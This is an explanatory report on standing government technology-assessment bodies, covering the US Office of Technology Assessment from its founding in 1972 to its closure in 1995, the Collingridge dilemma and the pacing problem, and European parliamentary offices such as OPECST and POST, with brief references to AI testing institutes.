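# Standing government institutions for long-term assessment of technology risks, including AI

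## What standing technology assessment is and why governments struggle to sustain it

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects, good and bad, to inform public decisions. The field began in the US Congress, which created an Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to study the side effects of technical progress. European parliaments began to follow in the 1980s. The network that now links such offices has more than twenty members across Europe, the Americas and East Asia, according to *Technology Foresight and Technology Assessment for Sustainable Development* (Plekhanov and Lim, 2025), a study for the UN trade and development body UNCTAD. Many ministries do similar work, and since 2023 several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI systems.

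Some of these bodies have not lasted. Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995. The Flemish parliament decided in October 2011 to close its institute because it believed a parliament should not finance research, according to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* of the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA).

### Assessment and its neighbours

Assessment offices often do three related kinds of work, or are housed with teams that do. Horizon scanning is the routine search for early signs of developments that may matter later. Foresight is the structured study of several possible futures, usually through scenarios, to test current policy. Model testing means running an AI model on set tasks to measure what it can do and how well its safeguards work.

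Classic technology assessment examines the consequences of a specific technology over the next few years, usually for a parliament or government with a decision to make. Classic foresight covers a broad field over a decade or more, usually for a ministry that funds research, and looks for opportunities more than for harm. Plekhanov and Lim, who draw this contrast, admit that it overstates the difference, since assessment offices have also taken up scenarios and scanning. Scanning is the most mechanical of these activities. In one European Union project, analysts searched databases of patents and scientific papers for sudden increases, assuming that a jump may indicate an early-stage technology. Experts proposed further signals, which the team checked against published work.

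The products differ widely, even on a single topic such as deepfakes, which are realistic fake video or audio of real people. A scanning team might write a one-page note reporting a jump in papers on AI-generated faces and recommending another look in six months. An assessment office might spend a year or two on a full report covering fraud, elections and evidence in court, with options for legislation and the drawbacks of each. The German parliament's office, TAB, has taken up the legal and social challenges of deepfakes. A foresight team would write several scenarios for 2045, perhaps one in which courts no longer accept video as proof, and ask whether today's rules of evidence would work in each. Model testers would ask one video generator for a thousand fakes of real politicians and report how many it produced. That count is the most exact of these results, but it goes out of date when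 the developer releases the next version.

### Standing bodies, commissions and regulators

A standing body has continuing staff, a budget and a mandate. A commission reports once and dissolves, which suits a question that will not change much after the report. Questions about emerging technologies usually do change. Austria's experience with nanotechnology shows how a temporary project can become more lasting.

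When the Austrian nanotechnology research programme started in 2003, risk researchers in Vienna proposed a parallel assessment, but the first safety projects did not start for more than three years. In 2007 the technology ministry funded NanoTrust, a nano-safety project at the Austrian Academy of Sciences. The ministry was the only funder for six years. The health and social affairs ministries and the workers' compensation board joined later, and NanoTrust had sought this broader funding to gain stability and credibility. The research project became a regular partner in Austrian policy on nanomaterials. This account comes from NanoTrust's own staff, in the OECD collection *Nine Technology Assessment Case Studies* (2023), so it is better evidence of their strategy than of their influence.

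NanoTrust also had to define the limits of its role. An assessment body investigates and advises, but leaves issuing rules, granting licences and punishing breaches to regulators. After a long debate, NanoTrust's staff ruled out any part in political decisions, and they make all their information public to protect their neutrality. A body that stays out of decisions in this way depends on people with power to read its work, because it cannot act on its findings itself.

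### Where a body can sit, and what its founders must decide

Standing technology assessment began in legislatures. *Seeing Technology Assessment with New Eyes* describes the US Office of Technology Assessment as an attempt to correct an imbalance between Congress and the executive over technological change. A parliament may rely on a committee of its members that invites experts, an office that carries out or commissions studies, or an independent institute that has parliament as its main client and often also tries to stimulate public debate.

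Bodies inside the executive are closer to the people who spend money and draft rules, but also to ministers who may dislike their findings. Japan has run large surveys of future science and technology roughly every five years since 1971, mainly to guide research funding. Peru's national planning centre runs an observatory that analyses technology trends every year. The state funds an arm's-length agency, but ministers do not direct it from day to day. The Austrian academy's institute works in much this way. An international organisation can pool experts and help countries that have no assessment office, as UNCTAD does with a seven-step assessment method for developing countries. But it has no legislature or ministry of its own to advise, and its members decide what to do with its advice.

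The body's founders face the same choices wherever it sits. The U.S. Congress settled all of them in one short law, the *Technology Assessment Act of 1972*.

| Design choice | What turns on it | What Congress chose in 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Who can abolish the body | A statute, with the office inside the legislative branch |
| Funding | Whether the body can plan beyond the current budget | At most $5 million for the first two fiscal years together, then whatever sums Congress judged necessary |
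| Appointment of the head | Whose confidence the head must keep | A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, appointed the director for six years and could remove the director sooner |
| Control of the agenda | Who can raise or bury an awkward subject | Committee chairs, the board, or the director in consultation with the board could start a study |
| Access to information | Whether staff can check what agencies and firms tell them | Federal agencies had to supply information on request; the board could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote |
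| Publication rights | Whether a sponsor can sit on a finding | Studies went to committees; the office could also publish them, unless secrecy law forbade it or the board withheld them on grounds listed in freedom-of-information law |

Establishing a body by law protects it from a hostile minister, because only the legislature can then abolish it, but does not protect its budget. Under the 1972 law that created the US Office of Technology Assessment, a later Congress could end the office's work without repealing anything, by voting it no money. The law also barred the office from operating laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities itself. An AI institute set up the same way could pay a contractor to test a model but could not run the tests in-house.

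### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) is the source of both the standard argument for starting early and the standard reason for doubting that it can work. When a technology is young, a government could steer it easily but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later the harms are plain, but firms, workers and users have come to depend on the technology, and "control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). A similar problem in AI policy, called the evidence dilemma, is having to choose between acting on thin evidence and acting too late.

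*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) finds that the dilemma rests on three assumptions, about time, knowledge and power. An assessment body mainly addresses knowledge, by trying to produce it early enough to be useful. Collingridge also addressed power, and did not think the dilemma hopeless. His remedies included preferring technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct and keeping several options open. On this reasoning, a system of many small plants is easier to change than one with a few very large plants and specialised infrastructure. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and Educational Technology*, objected that ease of correction is itself expensive, because someone has to pay for monitoring and for errors while the correction takes effect.

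*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that looks back over forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds the dilemma less binding in practice than Collingridge's starkest wording suggests. The United States has had one large commercial reactor failure, at Three Mile Island in 1979, with a projected death toll of zero, even though Collingridge treated nuclear power as the strongest case of the dilemma. The article credits layered safety systems and a small number of sites under competent operators. Pollution from new products has also proved manageable where the chemistry was already familiar. Control has been less successful where the causal mechanism was new, the harm depended on how people responded to the technology, or the capability was diffuse and ill-defined. General-purpose AI fits at least the last two descriptions.

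The same article finds that formal technology assessment has rarely informed collective decisions about risk in advance, and has tended to drift towards easier questions or become preoccupied with procedure. The records of individual offices are a better test of this sweeping judgement, but it comes from a writer who accepts the need for early knowledge.

A separate difficulty is the pacing problem, which is that technology changes faster than law. A legislature can understand a problem and still act years late. In Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), Marchant argues that American legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to react even as technical change has sped up. For example, Congress tied pollution deadlines to a particular ozone standard and made no allowance for changes in it, although the same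 statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically. For AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts month-to-month gains in capability with laws that take years to draft, negotiate and implement. Some current rules apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, but such thresholds are weaker now that developers can also improve a model by using more computing power when it answers.

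*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), on AI in robots and other machines, divides this delay into three stages: public institutions are slow to observe effects, to interpret them and to respond. An assessment body can shorten the first two stages, but better information does not make a parliament vote faster. Assessments can also take too long themselves. TAB has been moving away from studies that delivered results only after two years and now offers parliament quicker formats.

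Some lawyers doubt that new laws are needed to close the gap. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that general rules on negligence, fraud and consumer protection work well for new technologies, while statutes written for a single technology quickly become outdated and are hard to repeal. Manipulative website design, for instance, is mostly deception that existing law already forbids. This is a stronger argument against hasty statutes than against assessment, because judges still need to know what a new technology does before they can apply an old principle to it.

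### Why governments buy too little of it

Elections come every few years, and according to the introduction to Marchant and colleagues' volume, legislators often care more about re-election than about assembling the best facts. When a government pays for a warning about the next decade, the benefit goes to its successors, who may well be its opponents. If the warning prevents a harm, the people spared do not know whom to thank, and the office that issued it has trouble proving that the harm would otherwise have happened. TAB can point to mentions of its studies in parliamentary debates and to ministries that adopted some of its recommendations, but Plekhanov and Lim note that a project's impact is often hard to trace.

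The interests opposed to an early warning are easier to organise than the people it would protect. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to arrive later and fall on everyone. A company that stands to lose a product already knows it, but the people an early warning would protect may not know that they are at risk.

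Those companies also hold much of the information. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe political leaders who defer to a community of AI experts that includes technology executives. Fisher and Severini see sound reasons for this, since any workable regulation needs the companies' cooperation and most of the public understands the technology poorly. But forecasts of how AI will change society also rest on beliefs about history and technical progress, and engineers have no special authority on either. In May 2023 a large group of AI researchers and executives signed a statement warning of extinction from AI. Less than two weeks later the UN Secretary-General presented the warning as the view of scientists and experts, although experts were deeply divided. A standing body with its own specialists is one way for a government to get a second opinion, but the *International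 AI Safety Report 2026* finds that some institutions struggle to build such a staff.

The way economists discount future losses adds a further difficulty. To compare a future loss with spending today, an analyst calculates its present value. At a yearly discount rate r, a loss L that arrives in t years has a present value of L / (1 + r)^t. A loss of $100 billion in 50 years therefore has a present value of about $22.8 billion at 3%, but only about $3.4 billion at 7%. A $5 billion programme that was certain to prevent the loss would be worth funding at 3% but not at 7%, so the choice of rate can decide whether the programme is funded before anyone discusses the technology.

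Assessment can still be worth its cost after discounting. Even at 7%, a $10 million study pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that loss by 0.3 percentage points; at 3%, less than 0.05 points is enough. Whether a given study achieves even that is usually unknowable, which is again the problem of invisible success. Discounting also does not mean that harm matters less to the people who will suffer it. People usually justify discounting on the grounds that money invested now will grow and that later generations may be richer, and neither reason applies easily to deaths or irreversible damage. Discounting does not excuse ignoring nearer dangers, because the rate has much less effect over a few years. The same $100 billion loss in five years is worth about $86 billion today at 3% and $71 billion at 7%.

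### The minimal state

Some governments keep such bodies small, or do without them, on principle. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick defended a minimal state that would only protect people against force, theft and fraud and enforce contracts. He argued that a state that does more violates people's rights by forcing them to serve purposes they have not chosen. In everyday politics, "minimal state" is used much more loosely for governments that want few rules and small agencies. These governments often also support permissionless innovation, the principle that new technologies should be allowed by default and harms dealt with as they appear. They still pay for schools, pensions and scientific research, which Nozick's state would leave to private hands. Nozick's definition limits the dangers a state may act against, but not how far ahead it may look for them.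 His state could arguably include an office that warns of attackers using engineered pathogens, but it could not include one that advises on automation and jobs.

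## The US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

### What Congress wanted

In the early 1960s members of Congress voted on space, weapons and energy programmes that few of them could judge. The president had science advisers and agencies of engineers, while Congress relied mostly on hearings, where the expert witnesses often worked on the programme under discussion. In August 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett proposed a science office for Congress, complaining that committees took advice from the same scientists who had conceived a project and would spend the money. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) lists several such complaints from the decade before the office existed.

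The other motive was worry about technology's side effects. *Science and Congress*, a history of the office in The New Atlantis, traces the idea to the scepticism about technology that followed Rachel Carson's book on pesticides, *Silent Spring* (1962), and Ralph Nader's attack on the car industry three years later. Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House science subcommittee, consulted industrial and academic experts and in 1967 proposed an agency to study the effects of new technologies. Congress passed the bill five years later, after at least five versions. By then distrust of the White House had become the stronger motive. The Johnson administration had misled Congress about Vietnam, and members faced disputed decisions on anti-missile systems and a supersonic airliner. In the 1972 debate the Republican Chuck Mosher told the House that the executive's experts constantly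 "outmanned and outgunned" its members.

These motives required different kinds of work. Congress needed quick, practical advice to challenge an agency's testimony on the current year's budget, but anticipating side effects took slow research on questions no committee was yet asking. The Act called for both "early indications" of good and bad effects and help with matters already before Congress, without ranking one above the other.

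Critics feared an "Office of Technology Harassment" that would attack industry and add regulations. The management writer Peter Drucker expected a fiasco because he thought nobody could know the long-term effects of a new technology. Some in Congress thought its existing support agencies could do the work more cheaply, an objection raised again in 1995.

### An office under a board of politicians

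The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 (Public Law 92-484) put the office under a board of twelve members of Congress, split evenly between the parties and the chambers. The chair alternated between the House and Senate with each new Congress, and the director was the board's thirteenth, nonvoting member.

A 1970 bill would have reserved six of the board's fourteen seats for members of the public, and a 1971 version would have reserved four of eleven, according to an earlier Congressional Research Service paper on the drafting. The final Act gave the public no seats. It instead created an advisory council made up of ten outside members and the heads of the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes, and the Congressional Research Service, which answers questions from members of Congress. The council gave its views when the board asked for them. Daddario later testified that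 Congress had invented the council in a hurry and left its role ill-defined.

The office opened in early 1974 with Daddario as director, a first budget of $2 million and about forty staff. By 1995 its budget had reached $21 million to $22 million, depending on the count, although adjusted for inflation it had peaked in 1992. Congress capped the permanent staff at 143 from 1985, and temporary specialists and contractors brought the total to about 200. The office produced about 750 publications, including a few hundred book-length assessments as well as background papers, memoranda and workshop proceedings.

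The first years went badly. The even split of seats kept either party from outvoting the other, but it didn't stop several board members from placing their own aides on the staff. In May 1977 Daddario abruptly resigned, and newspapers reported that Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's chairman, had forced him out to install a long-time aide. A Republican left the board, calling it a "one-man operation", and a prominent Democratic member accused Kennedy of using the office for personal political purposes. Kennedy denied trying to monopolise the office and Daddario denied being pushed out, but the affair confirmed many conservatives' suspicions.

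Daddario's successor, the former Republican governor Russell Peterson, took control of hiring from the board, although one senator threatened to halve the office's budget if he did. Peterson also tried to shift the office towards long-term issues. With advice from more than 5,000 outsiders, he and his staff drew up a list of priorities that included water supply, food supply and disease prevention. Senator Orrin Hatch objected to a proposed study of population growth that mentioned contraception. Peter Blair, a former assistant director of the office, says in Statecraft's interview *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that the committee chairs on the board disliked the list because it competed with their own requests for the office's limited staff. Peterson left in early 1979.

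John Gibbons, a physicist who directed the office from 1979 to 1993, kept closer to what committees asked for. In 1992 he had five staff members review a sample of 18 reports, and they published their findings internally as *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993). Thirteen reports started from an existing problem and only five from a technology and its implications. The reviewers rated the policy analysis higher in the thirteen, and suggested that analysts may find current problems easier to grasp than future ones. Five reports are too few to prove that, but the proportions show how far the office had moved from early warning towards work on existing problems.

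### How a request became a report

One of the office's best-known studies, *Pharmaceutical R&D: Costs, Risks, and Rewards* (1993), examined a subject that sharply divided the parties. Congressional committees had worried about drug prices for more than thirty years. Critics accused drug companies of profiteering from taxpayer-funded research, while defenders pointed to the cost and risk of bringing a drug to market.

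A study like this usually began with informal talks between OTA analysts and committee staff, in which the analysts sometimes suggested the subject. The committee chair then made a formal request, normally with the senior member of the minority party. According to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, OTA's account of its procedures, staff checked whether they had the resources and could answer the question, and whether interest in it was broad and bipartisan. The director sent the board a proposal, and work began only if the board approved it.

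The office next chose an advisory panel of experts and interested parties. For the drug study it brought together economists, activists and company officials, including both liberals and conservatives. A panel met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. Its members did not have to agree, because the office alone took responsibility for the text. Meanwhile a team of two to six analysts read the literature, held workshops and hired contractors for case studies or data analysis. In the 1970s contractors had written many of the reports. Blair recalled that congressional staff found these hard to absorb, and the office's own analysts gradually took over the writing.

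The team's draft went to reviewers inside and outside the office. After revisions, the director approved the report and the board decided whether to release it. The office sent the full text to the committee that had requested it and a summary to every member of Congress, then published the report. The whole process usually took 18 to 24 months and cost around half a million dollars.

The drug study supported neither side, but both could use its finding that the National Institutes of Health and other public laboratories had no mechanism to protect the public's investment in drug discovery.

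### Options without recommendations

OTA reports usually offered Congress a range of options and left the choice to its members. On employers' use of lie detectors, for instance, a report might describe the likely effects of a ban, a licensing scheme for examiners and no federal action, rather than recommend a ban.

Blair dated the practice of not making recommendations to the aftermath of the office's first assessment, which did make them, something the office soon came to see as a mistake. The Kennedy affair then made it more dangerous to appear to take sides, and under Gibbons the office built its reputation on avoiding that appearance. In 1991, a joint project of two think tanks, one conservative and one centrist, found that members of both parties considered the office highly credible. *The Political Economy of Expertise* (Cato Unbound, 2019) attributes this largely to the office's efforts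 to avoid firm positions on policy. Roger Herdman, who succeeded Gibbons, told Reppert that the office's job was to bring Congress data, conclusions and options, "not recommendations" (*Internal Problems Confront OTA In Wake Of John Gibbons's Move*).

Yet nobody seems to have written down the rule against recommendations. The five reviewers of 1993 found no such ban in the Act or in any policy of the board or the director, and the office's staff disagreed about what it allowed. Seven of the 18 sampled reports contained explicit or implicit recommendations, so Blair's memory that the office made none after its first assessment is oversimplified. Most of the congressional staff the reviewers interviewed thought recommendations were risky, but many of them accepted that the office might have to make one when the evidence overwhelmingly favoured a single option.

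The reports listed options instead of making recommendations, but about eight of the 18 had little or no analysis of those options, such as what each would cost or whether it would work. Asked how they had developed the options, project directors most often mentioned brainstorming among the staff or "sitting and thinking". Congressional staff told the reviewers that options without analysis were hardly worth including.

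A list of options can also favour one side by leaving some out. Only a few of the sampled reports offered any option that would reduce the federal government's role. The reviewers thought this partly natural in an office that advised Congress, but warned that readers could take it for ideology. They heard no complaint that the reports consistently favoured one party, but they found lapses of objectivity in seven of the 18, most of them minor, and judged one report so one-sided that a critic could fairly call it advocacy. The review was an internal document, and the reviewers had no obvious reason to exaggerate the office's faults, so their criticisms are better evidence than their praise.

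### What the studies changed

OTA's 1983 polygraph study has one of the clearest links to a law. A committee had asked whether lie detectors work. OTA's analysts reviewed the existing research and did no experiments. They found no scientific basis for using the machines to screen personnel. In criminal investigations, the tests detected deception better than chance, but with substantial error rates. Five years later, Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which strictly limited employers' use of the tests. The New Atlantis gives the study much of the credit for the law, and the Supreme Court later cited the study.

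The best-known claim that OTA saved the government money concerns Social Security. In 1994 OTA examined the Social Security Administration's plan to spend more than $1 billion over five years on computers and network equipment. Its analysts found the upgrade sound but thought the agency had not worked out how the machines would improve service. Congress reduced the spending, using options from the report. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican member of OTA's board, put the saving at $368 million (Graves and Schuman 2020, *Science, Technology, and Democracy*). That amount would have funded OTA for more than sixteen years at its 1995 budget. However, the General Accounting Office had criticised the plan before OTA did, so the saving was not due to OTA alone. The figure also treats all the unspent money as a gain, whether or not the equipment would have been worth buying.

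Grassley made a much larger claim for the office's warnings about the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a federal body that subsidised substitutes for oil. He said they had helped to save $60 billion. Graves and Schuman calculate that this sum would have covered the office's costs for several thousand years, but they give the office full credit for a decision that had several causes. Falling oil prices had already made synthetic fuel hard to justify when Congress closed the corporation in the mid-1980s, and Grassley said only that the office had helped.

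The missile defence reports had the most visible political effect and did the office the most harm. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against ballistic missiles. In April 1984 OTA published a background paper on whether lasers and other beam weapons in space could shoot missiles down. Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, wrote it under contract. He considered the chance of success too remote to be the basis for "public expectation or national policy", which comes close to a recommendation. The Pentagon and the White House protested. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused at least one OTA division of putting the political aim of discrediting the programme ahead of balanced analysis. Gibbons had three analysts review the paper. They advised against withdrawing it, but Heritage described them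 as unsympathetic to missile defence.

OTA followed with a fuller and more cautious report in 1985. A third study, whose classified version ran to about 900 pages, concluded in 1988 that the system could at best destroy "a modest fraction" of incoming Soviet missiles. Democrats used it to argue for scaling the programme back. Blair, who worked at the office at the time, maintained that the dispute was technical and that the evidence against the original design was clear. But OTA had published the 1984 paper without the usual advisory panel, so critics could attack how it was produced without addressing its physics.

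Beyond a few such cases, the office's influence is hard to measure. Bruce Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the main scholarly study, found that the office did not visibly swing votes and mostly helped committees frame issues. Some of its help never appeared in a report. According to Blair, when Congress was debating clean air legislation in the late 1980s, committee staff from both parties asked OTA analysts to model how particular provisions would affect a given state. At other times Congress dropped a bill because of an OTA study, and that kind of influence is even harder to trace.

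Most congressional staff surveyed called the reports useful, but that measures approval more than effect. Most people interviewed for the 1993 review had time to read only the summaries. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* notes that opponents in a debate often cited the same report. This is good evidence that the reports were neutral, but they may not have changed anyone's mind. Many of the strongest claims also come from people with ties to the office, including Grassley and Blair. The record supports the view that committees relied on OTA and sometimes acted on its findings, but it does not support precise estimates of what the office saved.

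### The votes of 1995

The office was under pressure before the Republicans took control of Congress. A handful of conservatives tried to end its funding in 1993, and board members warned Herdman during his selection that money would be tighter and that reports had to come out faster. In November 1994 the Republicans won the House for the first time in forty years on a platform, the Contract with America, that promised to cut committee staff by a third. According to Graves and Schuman, the new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, was looking for a congressional agency to close before Congress demanded deeper cuts from the executive branch. David Mason of the Heritage Foundation made this argument openly at a hearing in April 1995. Although he praised OTA's work as good and useful, he urged Congress to abolish the office.

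In June Ron Packard, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's own budget, presented a spending bill with no money for OTA. The Democrat Vic Fazio proposed an amendment to save it. Amo Houghton, a Republican and former head of the glass company Corning, proposed providing $15 million instead of Fazio's $22 million and moving the work into the Congressional Research Service. The House chose Houghton's version by 228 votes to 201, but then refused by 214 to 213 to add it to the bill. Democrats protested that the Republican leadership had ignored two Democrats who were trying to vote. The next day the leaders agreed to cancel the result, and the House approved the $15 million by 220 to 204, according to *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (AIP's FYI, 1995). The Congressional Research Service later wrote in a history that the transfer amendment had failed,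 but the same history quotes a Senate committee report that records its adoption.

The Senate Appropriations Committee nevertheless wrote the office's closure into its version of the bill. On 20 July the Democrat Ernest Hollings proposed $15 million to keep the office's functions going, with a plan to merge it later into a larger office inside the Library of Congress. His Republican co-sponsors included Hatch, who had fought Peterson over the priority list sixteen years earlier. The Senate rejected the proposal 54 to 45, as AIP's FYI reported in *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995).

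The debate over OTA crossed party lines. Grassley, a Republican, defended the office on the Senate floor, while the Democrat Harry Reid called it a luxury that Congress could no longer afford. In *Congressional Reform* (1995), the House Democrat Lee Hamilton listed the downsizing of support agencies, including OTA, as a worthwhile reform. James Billington, the head of the Library of Congress, fought the plan for the library to absorb OTA's work, which might have cut into the library's own budget.

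Negotiators from the House and Senate agreed on 27 July to close OTA, as Sternberg reported in *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*. According to the Congressional Record, their agreement provided $3,615,000 for an orderly shutdown. The Record also shows a cut of $14,999,000 to the Congressional Research Service, almost exactly the sum that the House had voted for OTA's work. The office closed on 29 September 1995. President Clinton vetoed the spending bill a few days later, but only because he thought Congress should not fund itself before funding the rest of the government. An identical bill became law in November.

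### The case for closure and the replies

Robert Walker, who chaired the House Science Committee, said that too many reports arrived well after Congress had made its decisions. The office's own reviewers partly agreed. They put the average time for a report at 24 months, and congressional staff had complained to them that OTA would not do something more modest when a bill was imminent. Former staff replied that they mostly worked on "termites in the basement" rather than the "wolf at the door", meaning slow problems that come before Congress repeatedly. The reviewers also supported this view, since they knew of laws that drew on OTA reports from about five years earlier. They also described a good study of Moon and Mars exploration that took only about six person-months. The office could have produced more short studies without giving up its long ones, so its slowness was a better reason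 to reform it than to close it.

Packard admitted that OTA had "done a good job", but his main argument was that the General Accounting Office (GAO), the Congressional Research Service (CRS) and the National Academy of Sciences could do the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO employed auditors, that CRS was busy answering members' questions, and that both faced cuts of their own. The National Academies usually asked their panels to agree on a recommendation, while OTA set out disagreements, and the Academies' studies often took even longer than OTA's. The Senate Appropriations Committee wanted to close OTA, but refused to move its work to CRS because the two bodies' purposes and methods were "quite different". That reason undermined Packard's argument, because it implied that closing OTA would leave a gap.

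Gingrich objected that the office stood between members of Congress and scientists, who could talk to each other directly. Blair answered that Congress needed something like a house inspector, an independent person who could check what everyone else said about the property. On a subject such as drug prices, no single scientist could have explained the whole subject to members. They would have needed economists and industry experts, and a way to judge whom to believe.

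Republicans rarely mentioned bias in public, although many resented the missile defence reports. The New Atlantis gives that resentment considerable weight. Blair, like Graves and Schuman, thinks it mattered less than the symbolic value of closing an entire agency. The Heritage Foundation's conduct supports this view. It had attacked the missile defence paper in 1984, yet in 1995 Heritage's Mason suggested that OTA could serve as a model for other agencies, and still wanted it closed.

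Closing the office saved little money, since it cost about 1% of Congress's own budget and roughly 0.0015% of federal spending. But its supporters were easy to outvote because it worked mainly for committee chairs. According to Blair, when about a third of the members changed after the election, the newcomers did not know what the office was, and most of the chairs who had relied on it were no longer in charge.

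Cato Unbound draws on Bimber to argue that neutrality earned the office its credibility but also made it easy to cut. Neutrality cannot be the whole explanation, because the Congressional Research Service avoids recommendations even more strictly and lost only about 13% of its staff between 1994 and 1996. It answers hundreds of thousands of questions a year from members of every rank. The Congressional Budget Office, which also survived, estimates what bills will cost, so Congress needs its estimates whenever it legislates. Bimber noted that OTA never had such a formal role in lawmaking, and a member of Congress could go a whole career without needing one of its reports.

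### A law without money

Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, and the U.S. Code's section *Office of Technology Assessment* still states that the office "is hereby created". The office has had no staff since the winter of 1995–96 and no board since the Congress sitting at that time ended. To reopen it, Congress would only need to fund it and appoint a new board and advisory council. Supporters have tried several times, so far without success.

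The Act gave the office little protection because Congress had to fund it every year. Both chambers must agree to repeal a law, but both must also agree to fund an office, so an office can close when only one chamber wants it to. In the summer of 1995 the House had voted to continue OTA's work inside another agency, and the Senate had voted to stop it. If closure had required a repeal, that disagreement would have kept the office open. Under the annual budget, it left OTA with nothing unless the House's negotiators insisted, and they gave way. The compromise then returned to both chambers in a single bill that members could only accept or reject whole, and few would reject the budget of Congress over 1% of it.

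A founding law could reverse that default by granting money for many years at once or setting up an endowment. A later legislature could still take the money back, but both chambers would have to vote for it.

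## Technology assessment offices in European parliaments since 1983

The French parliament was the first in Europe to follow the US Congress in creating a technology assessment office. In the early 1980s its members debated the nuclear and space programmes and a plan to lay cable networks, and found that they could not judge the government's choices independently. In July 1983 both chambers voted unanimously to create the Office parlementaire d'évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques (OPECST). Denmark, the Netherlands, the European Parliament and Britain had their own bodies before the end of the decade, and in 1990 the European offices formally established the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment (EPTA) network.

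None of the European offices closely copied the American one, OTA. Congress had put politicians on OTA's board but left the writing to professional staff, while in France the politicians signed the reports themselves. Britain hired fewer than ten staff, compared with about 200 at OTA. Denmark kept members of parliament off the board and asked ordinary citizens for their verdict. EPTA's *Organisational rules* accept all three designs for full membership, provided that the body serves a parliament and has its own budget and secretariat.

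### Members as authors: OPECST and STOA

OPECST consists of 18 deputies and 18 senators, chosen in proportion to party strength in each chamber. A council of 24 scientists advises them. A parliamentary committee or the governing bureau of either chamber can request a study. The bureau can also do so at the request of 60 deputies or 40 senators, which gives the opposition a way to propose studies.

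The office then appoints rapporteurs from among its own members, usually a deputy and a senator, one from the majority and one from the opposition. According to the Assemblée nationale's *L'Office parlementaire d'évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques*, they begin with a feasibility study, after which the office can change the scope or, exceptionally, drop the subject. The rapporteurs hold hearings, visit sites and draft conclusions and recommendations with help from an official or scientific adviser. Finally, the whole office votes on whether to publish. A full report runs to several hundred pages and takes six to eighteen months. Since 2018 the office has also produced four-page notes in four to eight weeks, an idea it took from Britain.

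OPECST's rapporteurs can inspect the documents and premises of any state body, except on defence and state security. In 2011 two of them used this power to visit nuclear power stations unannounced. The office can also request the powers of a committee of inquiry for up to six months. OPECST (2023) reports that it had never done so, and attributes this to the office's established authority. That explanation flatters the office, and its members, who take most of their decisions unanimously, may also prefer to avoid conflict with ministers.

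Several French laws give OPECST recurring work. For example, it evaluates the national plan for radioactive waste, and parliament must consult it before any reform of bioethics law. OTA had no such regular place in lawmaking.

A dispute over a pesticide in 2026 exposed the weak point of the design. France bans acetamiprid, an insecticide that the rest of the European Union allows until 2033. In September 2025 the chair of the National Assembly's economic affairs committee asked OPECST to study the risks of this class of chemicals. The rapporteurs, the deputy Emeric Salmon and the senator Michaël Weber, came from opposed political camps but agreed on four recommendations:

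- assess pesticides' effects on biodiversity under realistic exposure;
- monitor pesticides across the EU after their approval;
- invest heavily in research on alternatives;
- insure farmers who have no effective alternative in the meantime.

An oncologist had told Salmon and Weber that acetamiprid does not cause cancer in humans. Salmon wanted the note to include this, but Weber did not, and they left it out. When the office met on 30 April 2026, Salmon asked for more hearings, including one with the European Food Safety Authority, whose opinions the draft cited. Weber replied that the draft rested on at least 80 scientific studies. Critics found the draft's tone apocalyptic and complained that it treated every uncertainty as evidence of harm. The note failed on a six-to-six vote, and the office cancelled that afternoon's press conference, according to OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 223* (2026).

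Less than three months later, the National Assembly passed an emergency farming law that opened the way for acetamiprid to return under an exemption, according to the parliamentary channel LCP's *Urgence agricole*. OPECST had a draft note on the question before parliament, but a tie among twelve of its 36 members was enough to stop publication. Publishing the note might not have changed the Assembly's vote. Some of the objections to the draft were reasonable scientific ones. But because the same politicians judge both the science and its political use, an outsider cannot easily tell whether scientific or political concerns decided the OPECST vote.

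The European Parliament's panel for Scientific and Technological Options Assessment (STOA) consists of members of the parliament, who choose the subjects of its studies. Outside researchers write many of the studies under contract, so the members do not have to defend every sentence as their own. Finland's Committee for the Future, which also consists of members of parliament, belongs to the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment (EPTA) network too.

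### A staff that serves parliament: POST and TAB

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) began without public money. A parliamentary delegation had visited OTA in the 1980s and wanted a similar office in Britain. The Conservative MP Ian Lloyd turned to members of the Parliamentary and Scientific Committee, which brings together politicians and scientific organisations, and proposed a "demonstrator" to prove the office's worth first. Learned societies and scientific foundations paid for it, supporters lent office space, and scientists contributed to its briefings. POST opened in April 1989, according to an LSE account.

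POST spent its first three years outside parliament as a charitable foundation. In 1992 both Houses took over its funding for a fixed term, and for most of the next decade it had to win renewal every five years. Committees of MPs reviewed it in 1991, 1995 and 2000. In the debate on the last review, the member who presented the committee's report argued that permanence would give the office and its staff security and allow a better career structure (Hansard, 2000). POST became permanent in April 2001.

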